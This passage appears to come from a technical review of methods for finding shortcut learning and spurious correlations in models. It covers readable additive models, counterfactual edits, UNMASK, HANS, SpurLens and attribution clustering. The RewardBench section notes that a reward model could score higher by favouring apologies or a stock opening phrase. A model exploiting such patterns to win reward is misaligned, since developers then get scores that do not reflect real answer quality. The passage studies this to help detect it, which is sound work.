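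Other curves revealed gaps in the data. The heart rate curve had an odd shape, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Rates in this range were apparently considered normal and stored as zero, which was the value for 91% of patients. The model also gave a lower risk to patients with no result for blood urea nitrogen, a kidney test, so a missing value was informative there too.

Larger models are harder to read. The hospital readmission model had more than 4,000 terms, so the researchers examined it one patient at a time, sorting the terms by how much each added to that patient's risk. This explains individual predictions well, but a wrong term that affects only a few patients could easily go unnoticed.

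Even a short list of terms can be hard to check. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the heat maps from popular methods fluctuate too much for experts to compare them with what they know. Koike's alternative limits the effect of each pair of features to a simple bell-shaped surface. On six data sets, it was about as accurate as standard GAMs and came close to GA²Ms.

### The argument for readable models

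In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should use readable models rather than opaque models with post hoc explanations for decisions that deeply affect people's lives. An explanation that matched the opaque model perfectly could replace it. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases, and users may not know which.

An explanation can also predict a model's outputs correctly but be wrong about the reasons for them. COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a simple model that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin points out that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so COMPAS could have produced similar scores without using race.

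Rudin argues that opaque models, usually defended as more accurate, often have no significant advantage on structured data, meaning tables of meaningful features such as age or blood pressure. A model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, was as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. Using more inputs also creates more chances for error. If each person's data has 130 entries and staff mistype 1% of all entries, about 73% of people will have at least one error in their data.

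Readability can improve accuracy. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set, but reading the models helped the team correct the data and discover false assumptions about where it came from, which improved the predictions significantly.

This argument is especially strong when spurious features are a concern, because a shortcut may explain an opaque model's higher score on a held-out test. But a readable model can also rely on spurious features. Logistic regression learned the asthma pattern, and the patients were safer only because somebody read the weight and changed it.

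### How much accuracy readable models lose

Rudin's claim about accuracy was easier to defend in 2018 than it is now. TabArena is a benchmark of 51 tabular data sets. One of its measures, as *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains, is the percentage by which the best method's error on a data set is lower than the error of the method in question, averaged over all the data sets. *TabAbax* (2026) gives the results as of October 2026:

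| Method | Average gap to the best method |
|---|---|
| LimiX-2 (foundation model) | 3.3% |
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 4.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 17.1% |
| Explainable boosting machine (readable) | 20.6% |
| Linear model (readable) | 33.8% |

The explainable boosting machine, a popular type of GA²M, is not far behind LightGBM, which was among the strongest methods until recently. The newest foundation models, which developers train in advance on many other tables, are well ahead of both. The ratings on the same leaderboard imply that Kumo-Tabular would beat the explainable boosting machine on about 98% of data sets, and LightGBM would beat it on about 71%. *TabArena* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, reported a gap of only 8.3% for LightGBM.

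These are averages, and the loss on a particular task may be negligible, as it was for pneumonia. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a simple model and measuring how much accuracy each more complex one adds. Sometimes even a GAM is more complex than necessary. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 data sets. Explainable boosting machines ranked first at predicting quantities but had only a slight advantage at yes-or-no classification, where most of the other methods performed about equally well.

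Additive models may also cope better with unfamiliar inputs. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) removed a whole region of inputs from the training data and tested models on it. Their GA²M lost less accuracy than LightGBM on 18 of 22 data sets. The median difference in R², a measure of fit with a maximum of 1, was 0.12. The average was 0.25, but two extreme cases account for much of that. The experiment did not include correlations that break after training, so it doesn't show that additive models are less vulnerable to spurious features. Some of the GA²M's curves also bent sharply where no data supported the bends.

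### Correlated inputs

When two features are correlated, a model can divide their effect between them in many ways. Suppose that everyone with asthma in the training data also wheezed, and nobody else did. A score of −0.6 for asthma and 0 for wheezing would give the same predictions as −0.3 for each, or +0.4 for asthma and −1.0 for wheezing. Someone who checks only the asthma term would approve the last version, because that term raises the risk, as a doctor would expect. But the two terms together still lower the risk of every patient with asthma.

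Real features are rarely so closely linked, but weaker correlations can have a similar effect. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing features and retraining the model would change the curves for correlated features. Removing asthma from the data could therefore shift part of its effect to wheezing, another of the 46 features. It is safer to examine related terms together.

### Whether people notice a visible error

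Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether seeing a model's formula helps people catch its mistakes. In four randomised experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some saw its formula and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight, and the simpler version was

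$$\text{price} = \$350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + \$1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - \$260{,}000.$$

This formula overvalues extra bathrooms. The model predicted a price of $1.19 million for a real 750-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which had sold for $649,000. The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model valued at about $1.5 million.

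In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions more accurately. But for the invented apartment, people who saw a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who saw no formula (p = 0.003). The two groups did not differ significantly on the real apartment. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US average, gave the same results.

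The effect disappeared in the third experiment, where 1,000 people made their own estimates before they saw the model. The researchers suspected that the formula distracted people from the strange layout, so in the fourth experiment they told some of the 800 participants that the apartment was unusual. People who saw the formula were again worse at correcting the model when they weren't given this warning, but there was no significant difference between the groups when they were.

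The participants were not experts, and all four experiments used the same kind of model and task, so doctors reading a risk score may behave differently. The study also tested people who used a model for individual decisions, whereas Caruana and colleagues read theirs to find faults before anyone used it. The formula was useful for finding faults in this study too, since Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the misleading apartments by looking at its large weight on bathrooms. The results are a reason to have experts check the terms before deployment and to warn users about unusual cases, rather than expect users to find errors.

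### Images and concepts

Additive models need inputs that each mean something on their own. A radiologist would learn nothing from a curve for the brightness of one pixel in an X-ray, and the meaning of a word in a text often depends on the words around it.

A concept bottleneck model tries to solve this by making the prediction in two steps, as *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes. First, a network estimates whether each concept on a list, such as "fluid in the lungs" or "enlarged heart", is present in the image. A second model then predicts the label from these estimates alone. If the second model is simple, people can see which concepts it uses and correct a wrong estimate by hand. Training usually requires images that people have labelled with the concepts.

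However, the estimates can carry hidden information, a problem known as leakage. Suppose the network gives "fluid in the lungs" a value of 0.90 when an X-ray has hospital A's marker and 0.80 when it has hospital B's. Both values mean "probably yes", but the second model can use the difference to identify the hospital. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage as

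$$I(\hat{C}_i;Y) > I(C_i;Y),$$

which means that the estimate of a concept contains more information about the label than the true concept does. Accurate estimates are not enough to rule this out, according to *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025).

Recent tests found leakage in some designs but not others. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffled the concepts in one test, so that a model relying on their meaning should do no better than chance. LF-CBM, an existing design, leaked strongly, while the paper's own design showed no sign of leakage. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage as how much more information about the label the estimated concepts carried than the true ones. The basic concept bottleneck scored 0.052, and two more elaborate designs scored 0.098 and 0.108. A fourth scored 0.002, but only because it predicted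 the label from the image instead of the concepts. A low leakage score therefore doesn't show that a model uses its concepts.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes rounding each estimate to yes or no, which removes the difference between 0.90 and 0.80. But the network that makes the estimates is still opaque. If fluid in the lungs was more common at hospital A in the training data, the network may use the marker to decide whether fluid is present. The readable part of the model would then show only that the diagnosis depends on fluid, which is what a radiologist would expect.

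## Testing a trained model by changing its inputs

When a network is too complex to interpret directly, developers can test whether it relies on a feature by changing that feature and checking whether the output changes. The cleanest way is a counterfactual edit, which changes an input as little as possible to add or remove one feature while keeping the correct label the same.

### Why an edit is better evidence than a comparison

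Suppose a pneumonia model gives an average probability of 70% to X-rays with hospital A's marker and 30% to X-rays with hospital B's. The 40-point gap could come from the marker, but it could also come from the patients' lungs, because hospital A has more ill patients. To find out, an auditor can replace marker A with marker B in hospital A's images and run the model again. If the average falls from 70% to 65%, the marker swap accounts for only 5 points, and the rest of the gap comes from other differences between the images.

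For *n* edited inputs, the average shift is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[p(y \mid x'_j) - p(y \mid x_j)\big],$$

where $x_j$ is the original input, $x'_j$ the edited one, and *y* the label that the feature is correlated with. In the example, Δ is 0.65 − 0.70 = −0.05. Differences between patients cancel out because the auditor compares each image only with its own edited version. DeGrave and colleagues used an edit of this kind when they swapped the text markers on two chest X-rays.

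It is hard to change only one thing in an image. A black box over the marker hides it, but the model may never have seen a black box in training and may respond to the box instead. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that avoids this problem for vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and process them as a list. The method drops one of the 196 patches from the list at a time, so nothing has to fill the gap, and records how much the model's confidence in the correct label falls. If confidence falls more on average for patches outside a box drawn around the object than for patches inside it, the model probably relies on something other than the object.

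Removing one patch at a time can miss a feature that appears in many places. In the NIH X-rays that Zech and colleagues examined, most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. If a model used this information, its predictions might barely change when any one region was removed. So a model may still rely on which hospital an image came from even if swapping the marker changes its predictions only slightly.

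### UNMASK: from suspicion to test

An auditor who edits inputs by hand must first suspect that the model relies on a particular feature. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automated both finding and testing such features in text classifiers. Its main data set was MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs similar to SNLI, each labeled entailment (the second sentence follows from the first), contradiction or neutral. Ravuru and Srivastava trained the language models BERT and RoBERTa on these pairs, then tested them. RoBERTa has much the same design as BERT but was pretrained on far more text.

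The procedure has six steps:

1. **Propose patterns.** The language model GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposes up to five superficial patterns per batch. It writes each one as a line of code that is true or false for any example, such as a check for "no", "not" or "never" in the second sentence. This produced 625 patterns.
2. **Check the code.** Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the code matches the description, and GPT-4o rewrites faulty code. After merging near-duplicates, 172 patterns remained.
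3. **Filter by statistics.** A program runs every pattern on the 5,000 examples and tests whether it is correlated with a label. A pattern has to pass on 70% of the examples and again on the other 30%. The researchers kept the ten patterns with the best scores for strength, frequency and precision.
4. **Look for suspicious errors.** The next check uses examples that contain the pattern but have a different label from the one it usually goes with. A pattern stays in the running if the classifier predicts the usual label for these examples more often than it does when the pattern is absent. All ten patterns passed for both classifiers.
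5. **Edit examples.** GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code from step 1 checks that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without seeing the intended answer. If the edit fails, GPT-4o tries again.
6. **Measure the shift.** UNMASK confirms a pattern if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average, with a *p*-value below 0.01.

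UNMASK confirmed nine of the ten patterns on BERT and six on RoBERTa, with the same patterns confirmed for all three random seeds. The table shows six of the ten. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the pattern is present, divided by the odds when it is absent. If 83% of the pairs with a pattern are contradictions, compared with a third of the pairs without it, the odds ratio is about 10.

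| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average shift (points) | Confirmed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.5 | −15.0 | Both |
| Second sentence more than 1.5 times as long | Neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 | Both |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "nothing", in the two sentences | Contradiction | 8.1 | −10.1 | BERT only |
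| "And", "but" or "however", then "never" or "always" | Contradiction | 3.4 | −6.7 | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | Contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 | Neither |

The strength of a correlation in the data was a poor guide to how much the classifiers relied on it. The pattern with the largest shift in the table had an odds ratio of only 3.5, while UNMASK did not confirm that either classifier relied on the pattern with the highest odds ratio.

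The evidence is too thin to support Ravuru and Srivastava's conclusion that neither classifier uses this last pattern. The average shift of −7.4 points is larger than the shift for one of the confirmed patterns. The test failed because the pattern is rare and only 27 examples had usable edits. The researchers estimate that the test had a power of 0.34, so it would detect an effect of the observed size only about a third of the time.

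### How far to trust the edits

The results depend on the edits leaving the correct label unchanged. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits, half from MNLI and half from a toxicity data set. The pattern was gone in 98 of them and the label was still correct in 94. Among the 50 MNLI edits, the label was still correct in only 45. If 10% of edits changed the correct label, as in the MNLI sample, and the classifier rightly lowered its probability by 50 percentage points each time, the average would fall by 5 points even if the classifier didn't rely on the pattern.

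The five failures were borderline cases, such as softening "never" to "rarely", so their effect was probably smaller. Faulty edits should also have affected both BERT and RoBERTa, since both received the same edited pairs. But for the three patterns that UNMASK confirmed only on BERT, RoBERTa's average shift was below 3 points, which suggests that faulty edits didn't cause BERT's shifts.

Film reviews served as a control. UNMASK found ten patterns in each of two collections, SST-2 and IMDB. All were sentiment words such as "terrible" or "excellent", with an average odds ratio of about 5. UNMASK had enough edits to test 5 patterns in SST-2 and 8 in IMDB, and confirmed none of them on BERT. The average shifts were only 0.26 points in SST-2 and 0.67 in IMDB.

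This shows that the procedure doesn't confirm every strong correlation. However, GPT-4o had to keep each review as positive or negative as before by expressing the same opinion in other words. The result means that BERT did not depend on those particular words, but BERT might still judge reviews by counting positive and negative words in general. The control also used only one seed.

Changing a model's inputs can show that it relies on a feature, but people still have to judge whether that feature is spurious. In CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, UNMASK confirmed all ten patterns on both classifiers. Six contained words for religious, racial or sexual identities, which a fair filter should not treat as signs of abuse. But the largest shift, about 67 points on BERT, came from words such as "idiot" and "stupid", and an insult is a good reason to call a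 comment toxic.

Ravuru and Srivastava also state several limits of UNMASK. It can only find patterns that a line of code can express, which excludes topic, style and anything that depends on meaning. An edit cannot hold every other property of the text fixed. When several patterns occur in one example, the edits remove them together, so the measured shift is an upper bound on the effect of each one. In a stricter test that removed one pattern at a time, UNMASK confirmed nine of the ten toxicity patterns on BERT.

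The automated search finds patterns that simpler methods miss. When the researchers ranked single words in CivilComments by their correlation with toxicity, the top ten were all insults. UNMASK found patterns covering six of the eight identity groups that human annotators had marked, without using their annotations. A full run on MNLI cost about $10 in language model fees.

### Patterns in a reward-model benchmark

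Developers train chatbots partly with reward models, which score answers according to how much people would prefer them. RewardBench 2 is a test for these models. Each item has a prompt, an answer that the model should prefer and one that it should reject. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the first three steps of UNMASK on its six parts and found strong patterns in most of them:

| Part | Pattern | Points to | Odds ratio |
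|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Prompt about personal information, answer with a refusal phrase | Preferred answer | 161 |
| Safety | Apologetic words | Preferred answer | 25.5 |
| Math | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Preferred answer | 22.7 |
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected answer | 6.4 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected answer | 6.1 |
| Factuality | Section headings | Preferred answer | 2.8 |

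None of the 95 candidate patterns passed in the part that tests precise instruction-following. In the part called Ties, the names of the Hogwarts houses from Harry Potter predicted the preferred answer, an obvious accident.

These are correlations in the benchmark, as the researchers did not test a reward model here. They show that a reward model could score higher by favouring apologies or a stock opening phrase, but not that any model does. Some of the patterns may also be legitimate, since refusing to reveal personal information is often the right answer. Testing whether a model relies on these patterns would take the remaining steps, with edits such as removing the stock phrase from a solution without changing the mathematics.

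### Challenge sets

An older way to test for a suspected shortcut is to write new examples in which it gives the wrong answer. HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen published in 2019, does this for word overlap. In every pair, the second sentence uses only words from the first, but it follows from the first in only half of them. The pairs in which it doesn't follow fall into three categories, illustrated here with made-up examples:

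- *Lexical overlap*: "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" does not imply "The judge thanked the lawyer".
- *Subsequence*: "The student near the teacher laughed" does not imply "The teacher laughed".
- *Constituent*: "If the train left, the guard waved" does not imply "The train left".

A model that equates overlap with entailment gets every pair in these categories wrong. Ravuru and Srivastava report the following accuracies, averaged over three seeds:

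| Test | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| HANS overall | 52.4% | 74.5% |
| Lexical overlap, does not follow | 9.5% | 80.5% |
| Subsequence, does not follow | 1.4% | 30.2% |
| Constituent, does not follow | 5.3% | 40.7% |

BERT classified 84.6% of held-out MNLI pairs correctly, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. On HANS it did little better than chance, because it predicted "entailment" almost every time.

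HANS and the edits test models differently but support the same conclusion about word overlap. A challenge set alone is less conclusive, because a model may get unfamiliar sentences wrong for other reasons, such as not understanding the passive voice. The set also covers only the shortcuts its creators thought of. But developers can reuse it on every new model with almost no extra work.

### Multimodal models and missing objects

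Photographs are harder to edit convincingly than sentences, so *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) compares different photographs instead. It tests multimodal language models, which answer questions about images. For each kind of object, GPT-4 lists up to 32 things that often appear with it, such as a road with a fire hydrant. For each of these cues, an object detector ranks a large collection of photographs by how clearly the cue appears. The researchers take the 50 or 100 photographs at each end of the ranking and ask the model, in three different wordings, whether it sees the object.

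They do this once with photographs that contain the object and once with photographs that don't. The table shows how often five models answered "yes" for the COCO collection of everyday photographs, using the cue with the largest effect for each object:

| Model | Object present, with cue | Object present, without cue | Object absent, with cue | Object absent, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
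| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

The models missed more objects when the cue was absent and more often reported objects that were not there when it was present. For example, a bird feeder led LLaVA to report a bird. On a second collection, a subset of ImageNet, the cue made such false reports about 10 to 26 times as common, depending on the model.

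These comparisons have the same weakness as the two-hospital example. A hydrant in a warehouse may also be smaller, darker or partly hidden, which could explain some of the missed objects. Picking the cue with the largest effect also exaggerates the gap, because chance partly determines which cue that is. Hosseini and colleagues compared the gaps with a random baseline and found them too large to be explained by chance alone. In a separate check, people and the object detector agreed at least 90% of the time on whether a cue was present.

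In another experiment, which was closer to editing the photographs, they removed the image patches that contained the object and asked three of the models about it again. On COCO, the models still reported the object in 35% to 40% of the photographs with the cue and in 15% to 16% of those without it. On completely black images, the rate was at most 5.5%. The background therefore had a large influence, although the models may also have inferred the object from the shape of the missing area.

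The researchers told the models to concentrate on the object, to describe the image first, or to beware of a named cue, but none of these instructions solved the problem. Naming the strongest cue cut Qwen2-VL's false reports in photographs with the cue from 9.5% to 4.8%. But the share of real objects it recognised without the cue also fell, from 91.9% to 88.9%. The warning seems to have made the model less likely to answer "yes", rather than better at recognising objects.

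### What more pretraining fixed

RoBERTa's extra pretraining helped with the language-inference task. It relied on fewer of the ten patterns than BERT and scored 22 points higher on HANS. Its worst-group accuracy on MNLI, with groups defined by label and negation, was 71.3%, compared with BERT's 62.1%. RoBERTa classified most of the lexical-overlap pairs correctly but still got about 70% of the subsequence pairs wrong.

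The order reversed on the toxicity task, where BERT's worst-group accuracy was 59.0% and RoBERTa's was 55.7%. Both models relied on all ten patterns, and removing identity words lowered their predicted probability of toxicity by 43 to 52 points.

Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that models with stronger pretraining may absorb demographic shortcuts more deeply. A difference of 3.3 points between two models is weak evidence for that, but it does show that pretraining did not remove the problem. One likely reason is that pretraining on general text teaches a model how word order changes meaning, which makes the overlap shortcut less useful, but not that identity words are harmless. Online abuse often contains those words, and the toxicity training data repeat the correlation.

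BERT and RoBERTa are small, old models, so the result may not apply to current ones. But the SpurLens results still show the problem in one newer model, Qwen3.5, from 2026. Its gaps were smaller than Qwen2-VL's on COCO but larger on ImageNet, where it reported absent objects in 18.8% of photographs with the cue, compared with 12.1%. Hosseini and colleagues warn against ranking models by these numbers, since the cue can differ between models.

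### Finding the exceptions without labels

Every test described so far requires developers to name the feature they want to test. Other methods look for training examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, even if nobody knows what the shortcut is. Developers can then look at what these examples have in common, or give them more weight in a second round of training.

To use Just Train Twice (JTT), which Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues published in 2021, developers train a model briefly, collect the training examples it gets wrong, and train again with those examples weighted more heavily. This makes sense if the network learns the shortcut first, as in LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis, because the early errors will then mostly be minority cases.

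The first round has to stop at the right moment, because if it runs too long, the model memorises the exceptions and the errors disappear. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, points out that developers usually choose this moment using validation data with group labels, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. Early errors can also be misleading. In Ravuru and Srivastava's tests, JTT raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by 5.8 points but lowered RoBERTa's by 2.0. They could not use it for toxicity because BERT made too few errors on the training data.

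Kumar's method works on a fully trained model. The idea is that the model classifies majority examples by a shared rule but memorises the exceptions one by one, so a small disturbance should upset the exceptions more easily. Kumar tested this on Waterbirds, the bird pictures with mostly matching backgrounds. He blurred each training image and flagged it if the model's answer changed:

| Group | Images | Flagged |
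|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 7.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 70.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 69.6% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 3.5% |

The method found 169 of the 240 minority images, or 70%. Most of the 462 flagged images were false alarms, because the majority groups are much larger. Kumar then trained a new model, sampling flagged and unflagged images of each kind of bird equally often. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when he used the true group labels. Accuracy on the majority groups fell by at most two points, so the false alarms did little harm.

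The blur may have worked for another reason. It removes fine details, such as a bird's beak and feathers, but leaves the broad colours of the background. A model given a blurred landbird on water may predict "waterbird" because only the water is still recognisable. If so, the method works only if the shortcut survives the blur. A small hospital marker or faint scanner noise would not survive, and the method might then flag majority images instead. Kumar tested only one data set, one seed and one strength of blur, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

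### A test by outsiders

People outside a company can test its model by changing inputs, because this requires no access to the model's parameters or training data. In 2021, journalists at Bayerischer Rundfunk, Bavaria's public broadcaster, tested software that estimates job applicants' personalities from video interviews. The journalists did not know the correct scores, but they did not need to. Personality does not depend on the wall behind a person, so changing only the wall should not change the scores.

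As Bayerischer Rundfunk's *Blackbox Reporting* (2023) explains, the team produced several hundred clips in two ways. An actress answered the interview questions in different outfits, using the same words and style each time. Video producers also altered existing recordings of a diverse group of people, changing one factor at a time. The digital edits are the stronger evidence, because even a good actress cannot repeat a performance exactly. The software's assessments sometimes differed considerably, and it could assign the same person quite different character traits depending on the background.

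According to Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable*, the software came from Retorio, a company in Munich. It scored people on five personality traits. It rated the actress as less conscientious when she wore glasses and much less neurotic when she wore a headscarf. It rated another test subject as much more conscientious and less neurotic when there were pictures or a bookshelf in the background. Darkening the video of a Black woman lowered her score for agreeableness and raised her score for neuroticism. Changes to the sound had little effect, although the company said the software also analysed voice and language.

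BR has used the same approach on image filters. Two of four commercial systems gave a low "raciness" score to a video of a bare-chested male reporter. When he put on a black bra, which covered more of his body, both rated the video as very racy.

Retorio responded to the interview test by saying that such factors also count in a normal job interview. That may be true of human interviewers, but it is an odd defence because Retorio has advertised its product as assessing people "irrespective of gender, age & ethnicity". The response also doesn't explain why a bookshelf should count as evidence of character.

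In *Does AI Debias Recruitment?*, Drage and Mackereth (2022) critiqued hiring software from three companies, and they chose Retorio partly because of BR's findings. The second company was myInterview, whose personality scores changed when journalists at *MIT Technology Review* took its test in a different language. The third, HireVue, had stopped using AI to analyse video after an external audit. Anyone can now try a similar experiment with the University of Cambridge's *Personality Machine*, by putting on glasses or changing the lighting and watching their scores change. It is unclear whether Retorio changed its software in response to BR's test.

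## Auditing what the model represents inside

Editing inputs works best when an auditor already knows what to edit. An auditor with access to the model can also look for candidate features in large collections of attribution maps, in the model's activations, and in how training changes its parameters.

### Sorting thousands of attribution maps

An attribution map covers only one prediction, and nobody can study thousands of maps one at a time. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps into groups so that people only have to examine a few:

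1. Calculate a map for every image of one class. The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the model's score for the class and passes it backwards through the layers. If neuron *j* has a share $R_j$ of the score and input *i* contributed $z_{ij}$ to that neuron, the input's share is $R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}} R_j$. The shares of all the pixels add up to the score.
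2. Shrink the maps to a small grid, such as 20 by 20.
3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it, and calculate the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes these links. If the maps formed four completely separate groups, exactly four eigenvalues would be zero. Real groups overlap a little, so the sign to look for is a few values near zero followed by a jump.
4. Inspect the groups, starting with the classes that have the clearest jump.

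The best-known result comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of its horse pictures had a copyright tag near the bottom edge. An older type of classifier, built on hand-designed image features, had an average precision of 80.45% for horses, almost the same as a neural network's 81.60%. SpRAy found four groups among the older classifier's maps. The maps in one group highlighted the horse and rider, and those in another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. The maps in the other two groups highlighted the tag, one group for upright pictures and one for wide pictures.

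Maps alone would be weak evidence, since Clark and colleagues found that they can highlight a watermark the model does not use. Lapuschkin and colleagues also tested the models on edited pictures. When they removed the tag, the older classifier no longer recognised a horse, and when they added one to a picture of a sports car, it labelled the car as a horse. Removing the tag had almost no effect on the neural network's output.

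The researchers had already noticed the tag by looking at individual maps, so this example shows only that SpRAy can recover a known shortcut. SpRAy also found a new shortcut in the neural network. The network needed square images, so the researchers had filled the borders by repeating the edge pixels. For aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue strips, and the network had learned to use them. Inspecting maps by hand for all 20 classes had not revealed this. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) used SpRAy to study a shortcut created by another image preparation step, the routine removal of the skull from brain scans.

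SpRAy works well when only some images of a class contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender coloured half of the handwritten zeros in a data set red and left the other digits white, and the maps for zeros split clearly into a colour group and a shape group. If every zero had been red, the maps might have formed only one group, with no contrast to notice. The method also takes a lot of work when there are many classes. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) notes that comparing the eigenvalues of all classes by hand is not feasible, and extends the method to larger data sets.

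### Comparing maps from three models

Grouping maps helps little if people cannot see what the highlighted regions have in common. For example, a network can predict a patient's sex from a brain scan, but clinicians generally cannot say which features reveal it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) replaces visual inspection with a statistical test called OSCAR. The test compares three models: the one under audit, a reference model trained for the same task on balanced data, and a model trained to predict the suspected attribute, such as sex.

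OSCAR divides each image into regions, ranks them by their average importance on the attribution map, and takes each region's median rank over all test images to get one ranking per model. If the audited model uses sex as a shortcut, its ranking should resemble the sex model's ranking more than the task alone would explain. OSCAR therefore uses linear regression to predict these two rankings from the reference model's ranking, then correlates the residuals to get a partial correlation.

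The researchers tested OSCAR on hair colour in celebrity photographs, fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. In the first two data sets, sex matched the label in 9,950 of 10,000 training images. The partial correlation was 0.85 to 0.97 for hair colour, 0.76 to 0.92 for the X-rays, and 0.89 for the brain scans. As the researchers added more exceptions to the training data, the partial correlation fell towards zero for the X-rays and became negative for hair colour.

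OSCAR's significance test shuffles the regions as if they were independent. Neighbouring regions usually get similar scores, so the test's *p*-values are probably too small. The correlation also falls as the shortcut weakens, which is better evidence that the method works.

OSCAR needs roughly aligned images, a recorded attribute and enough balanced data to train the reference model. A developer with a good balanced model could deploy it instead, but balancing often means discarding data, and OSCAR can help show whether this is necessary. Its rankings average over the whole data set, which can hide a shortcut that affects only some images. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) address this in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* by comparing the three models on each image and then grouping the results, much as SpRAy groups maps. They found several patterns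 with different error rates within the same data set.

### Why a successful probe does not show reliance

Linear probes examine a model's intermediate layers, whereas attribution maps describe its input. A linear probe is a linear or logistic regression that predicts a concept from a layer's activations. Ravichander and colleagues showed with verb tense that a probe can predict a concept accurately even when the concept is irrelevant to the model's task.

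Achara and colleagues tested how well a probe could predict sex from their models' representations just before the final step. For one type of network, the probe's AUROC on chest X-rays was 0.924 when training had linked sex to the diagnosis and 0.909 when the training data were balanced. For models classifying hair colour, the figures were 0.982 and 0.972. The balanced models did much better on their worst group, so the probe scores were a poor guide to how much the models relied on sex. Another type of network showed a larger difference on the X-rays, 0.877 against 0.758, but sex was still fairly easy to predict from the balanced model.

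A probe can also succeed when the layer doesn't encode the concept separately. As with the attribute models in G-AUDIT, a probe could predict the hospital from a layer that encodes only the disease if the two were correlated in the audit images. The probe's score would then reflect that correlation, regardless of what the model learned in training.

### ICON: dividing up a layer's variance

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, try to solve this by analysing all the concepts together. ICON estimates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains once the others have had their share:

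1. List the recorded concepts for each image, such as sex, age and scanner settings, and add the correct label to the list. Record the layer's activations for the same images.
2. Find a weighted combination of the concepts and a weighted combination of the activations that vary together as strongly as possible. With *C* for the table of concepts, *H* for the activations, and *u* and *v* for weights of length 1, this means maximising $\text{Cov}(Hu, Cv)$. Subtract this pair from the data and look for the next one, until a new pair adds less than 1% to the total squared covariance. Statisticians call this procedure partial least squares.
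3. Within each pair, order the concepts by the size of their weights and add them one at a time to a regression that predicts the combined activations. Each concept gets credit only for the variance that the concepts before it did not explain.
4. Convert these credits into shares of the layer's total variance and add them up over all pairs.

The shares and the unexplained remainder $\sigma^2$ always add up to 1:

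$$\sum_k \text{Imp}(c_k) + \sigma^2 = 1.$$

Suppose sex explains 40% of the variance in one set of combined activations, and income is related to those activations only through its correlation of 0.5 with sex. Tested alone, income would seem to explain 0.5² × 40% = 10% of the variance. In ICON, sex comes first and is credited with the full 40%, leaving 0% for income.

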